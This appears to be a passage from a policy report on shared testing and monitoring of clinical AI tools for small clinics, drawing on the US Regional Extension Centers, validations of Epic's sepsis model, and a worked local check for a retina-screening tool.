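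The Practice Network has published little about its results, but a much larger scheme has a full evaluation. From 2010, the US government funded 60 organisations as Regional Extension Centers, to help small practices, rural clinics and safety-net providers adopt electronic patient records. It modelled them on the advisers who had taught farmers new methods for a century. American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016) puts the cost at more than $700 million. Each centre got a basic grant, plus up to $5,000 for every clinician who enrolled, adopted a system and used it to the required standard.

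The centres usually gave free advice because most thought that small practices would not or could not pay. Staff visited often, sometimes every two weeks, and the rural centres hired people who already lived in the area. Some centres taught clinicians to do the work themselves, while others took them through every step.

Among doctors in small or poorer practices, 68% of those who joined a government-funded advice service earned the government's bonus for using electronic records properly, against 12% of those who did not join. The evaluators tried to compare similar doctors but could not find out why some had not joined. Doctors who joined may simply have wanted the bonus more. The bonus was worth up to $44,000 or $63,750 per clinician, depending on the insurance programme, which is several times what the government spent on advice. An advice service for AI without such a bonus would probably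 achieve less.

More than 120,000 clinicians reached the first standard with a centre's help, according to Health Data Management's *As funding ends, Regional Extension Centers adjust business models*. The cost works out at about $5,800 per clinician. By comparison, giving every community health centre an $11,500 audit like Stanford's would cost about $16 million.

Poor software and bad behaviour by vendors still stalled many practices, and the advisers' centres never found a reliable remedy. The law required vendors to have a certificate before the bonus applied, but evaluations after installation "were never effective", according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*. Almost 90% of clinics now have electronic records, so the programme is good evidence that shared advisers can spread a technology, but it is weak evidence that they can make it safe.

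### A sepsis alarm in four hospital systems

Another objection to shared testing is that a tool can pass a central test and then fail at a particular clinic. The best-known example is an alarm for sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Epic, which sells the leading US patient record system, released the alarm's first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

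University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model had an AUROC of 0.63, far below the company's own figures. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the setting the researchers used, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

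Epic disputed the result. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said the company's analysis wasn't wrong but had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise. Some of the failure therefore came from the original test. An independent laboratory with a better definition of sepsis might have caught it before any hospital bought the model.

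Shared assurance would not have removed the differences in performance between hospitals. The same model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's tools as a group did worse and varied more in real use than the company had reported.

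The second version gives a cleaner test of the objection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and defined sepsis the same way in each. They calculated the alarm setting each system would need to catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
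|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | One academic hospital | One academic hospital | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who set off the alarm | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alarmed patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

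The central result Epic reported for the new version, an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, was a fair guide to how well the model ranked patients. The alarm setting did not carry over between hospitals. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's setting of 37, and Emory's nurses would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's setting of 14.

The model did best at MetroHealth, the safety-net hospital, which goes against the assumption that tools always work worse for poorer patients. Wong and colleagues think this is partly because patients there more often arrived with sepsis, which is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long and complicated stay. However, MetroHealth has its own research centre for clinical data, so it isn't a typical safety-net provider. All four health systems had also retrained the model on their own patients, so the study can't show how it would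 perform without retraining.

Some of the variation came from how quickly each hospital ran its blood tests, not from the model's design. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so it couldn't reliably score between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases that early, depending on the hospital.

### Which checks clinics can share

The sepsis results suggest dividing the work by what stays the same from site to site.

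| Check | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a large, varied group of patients | The pool | A small clinic has too few cases |
| Accuracy for each age or ethnic group | The pool | Each group is smaller still |
| Rare but dangerous mistakes | The pool | One clinic might wait years to see one |
| Security and contract terms | The pool | They are much the same for every buyer |
| Whether the clinic's equipment and records give the tool what it needs | The clinic | Cameras, laboratories and habits differ |
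| The alarm setting | The clinic, with a method from the pool | It ranged from 14 to 37 for one model |
| What staff do with the result | The clinic | It depends on workload and training |
| Changes over time | Both | The clinic collects samples and the pool adds them up |

The alarm setting needs particular care because a model can have a good AUROC and still have a bad alarm setting. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* gives the example of a model with an AUROC of 0.9 that overestimates every low-risk patient's risk by ten percentage points. If doctors treat everyone who scores above 10%, a patient with a true risk of 0.1% scores 10.1% and gets a treatment they don't need. The review found that researchers had checked for this kind of error in only a third of the models that hospitals had put into use.

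A pool can also design a test for clinics to run themselves. The Leapfrog Group, a US non-profit founded by employers, does this for prescribing software. Hospital staff enter orders for imaginary patients, including some dangerous orders, and see which ones their system flags.

### The smallest useful local check

A small clinic has too few patients to prove that a tool is accurate, and it shouldn't try to. Riley and colleagues simulated repeated checks of a model whose risk estimates were perfectly correct, using 100 patients in each check. Among patients the model put at 0% to 5% risk, the share who became seriously ill ranged from 0% to about 30%. They report a rule of thumb that studying errors in risk estimates in detail takes at least 200 patients with the condition and 200 without. If another organisation has already done that work, the clinic only needs to check whether something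 has gone badly wrong at its own site.

The rural clinic with 400 diabetic patients has a retina reader that should catch 93% of disease and clear 91% of healthy patients. The clinic could first run the tool silently, with staff saving its results but not acting on them. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends this step before a tool influences care. If each patient comes once a year, the clinic would see the next 100 in about three months, and about 12 of them should have the disease. It could then invite back about 18 patients whom a specialist has already diagnosed, to bring the total with the disease to 30. It may have to include a few patients from a neighbouring clinic with the same camera.

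A human grader reads every photograph without seeing the tool's answer. At five minutes per patient, grading 118 patients takes about ten hours. The clinic then compares the grader's answers with the tool's and counts the cases the tool missed. A tool that works as advertised should miss about two of the 30. The clinic could decide in advance to stop if the tool misses six or more.

| Share of disease the tool really catches at this clinic | Chance that the check stops it |
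|---|---|
| 93%, as advertised | 2% |
| 85% | 29% |
| 70% | 92% |

The check is good at finding severe failures, such as a camera the software can't handle, but it usually fails to detect a moderate decline. The clinic can stop at the sixth miss.

The clinic should also count the healthy patients whom the tool flags. About 8 false alarms among the 88 healthy people in the first group would be normal, but 16 or more would be a reason to stop, because each person flagged may travel hours to a specialist unnecessarily. The clinic should also stop if the tool rejects far more photographs than the provider reported. Any missed case that threatens someone's sight should go to a specialist before the trial continues, even if the total is still low.

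If the tool passes, staff can start using it and have a grader re-read five all-clears a month. On AEYE's figures, about one all-clear in 94 would be wrong, so the clinic would expect less than one mistake a year, too few to notice a change in the error rate. Fifty clinics that combined their results would expect about 32 a year. If the error rate doubled, they would see about 64, an increase they could easily detect. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry monitors imaging tools in real use, according to Awais and Rehman. Each clinic should repeat the first check whenever it changes its camera or the provider changes the model.

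A chatbot that drafts advice needs a different local check, because its worst mistakes can be rare. If clinic staff read 100 replies and find no harmful ones, the true rate of harmful replies could still be about 3%. A pool could read thousands of replies, so the clinic's own reading is more useful for finding local errors, such as advice to order a test that the clinic can't do.

### Capture, donors and mistakes that spread

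Large members can steer a pool towards their own needs without bad intent. Founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million to CHAI, and some startups shared revenue with it instead of paying a membership fee. Anderson's account of why the laboratories closed draws heavily on the problems of one of the best-funded hospitals in the country. That hospital had models to monitor, whereas a clinic that has not yet bought any may have more use for testing before purchase, the service CHAI dropped. In 2025 CHAI also announced a partnership with the national association of community health centres to create standards for poorer providers and test tools with them, but it has so far published more plans than results.

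Pools that serve poor organisations usually depend on outside funding because their members have little money. The Regional Extension Centers planned to charge for advice when their federal grants ended, although most had concluded that small practices would not pay. Some had lost staff and expected competition from private consultants. If a pool closed, a clinic that relied on its monitoring would still be running the tool, but nobody would add up the errors.

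One mistaken approval has already reached many countries at once. In 2004, WHO removed several HIV medicines made by Cipla and Ranbaxy from its prequalified list. Inspectors had found that outside laboratories could not properly support the studies meant to show that the generics matched the original drugs. But WHO also found the fault and could warn every buyer through a single list.

The United States has no such list for clinical AI. In August 2026, ECRI, a non-profit that investigates medical equipment, began asking hospitals to report AI errors and malfunctions to a shared network (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). ECRI can investigate and warn, but cannot order anyone to stop using a tool. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study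 and nearly three years after Epic released a better version.
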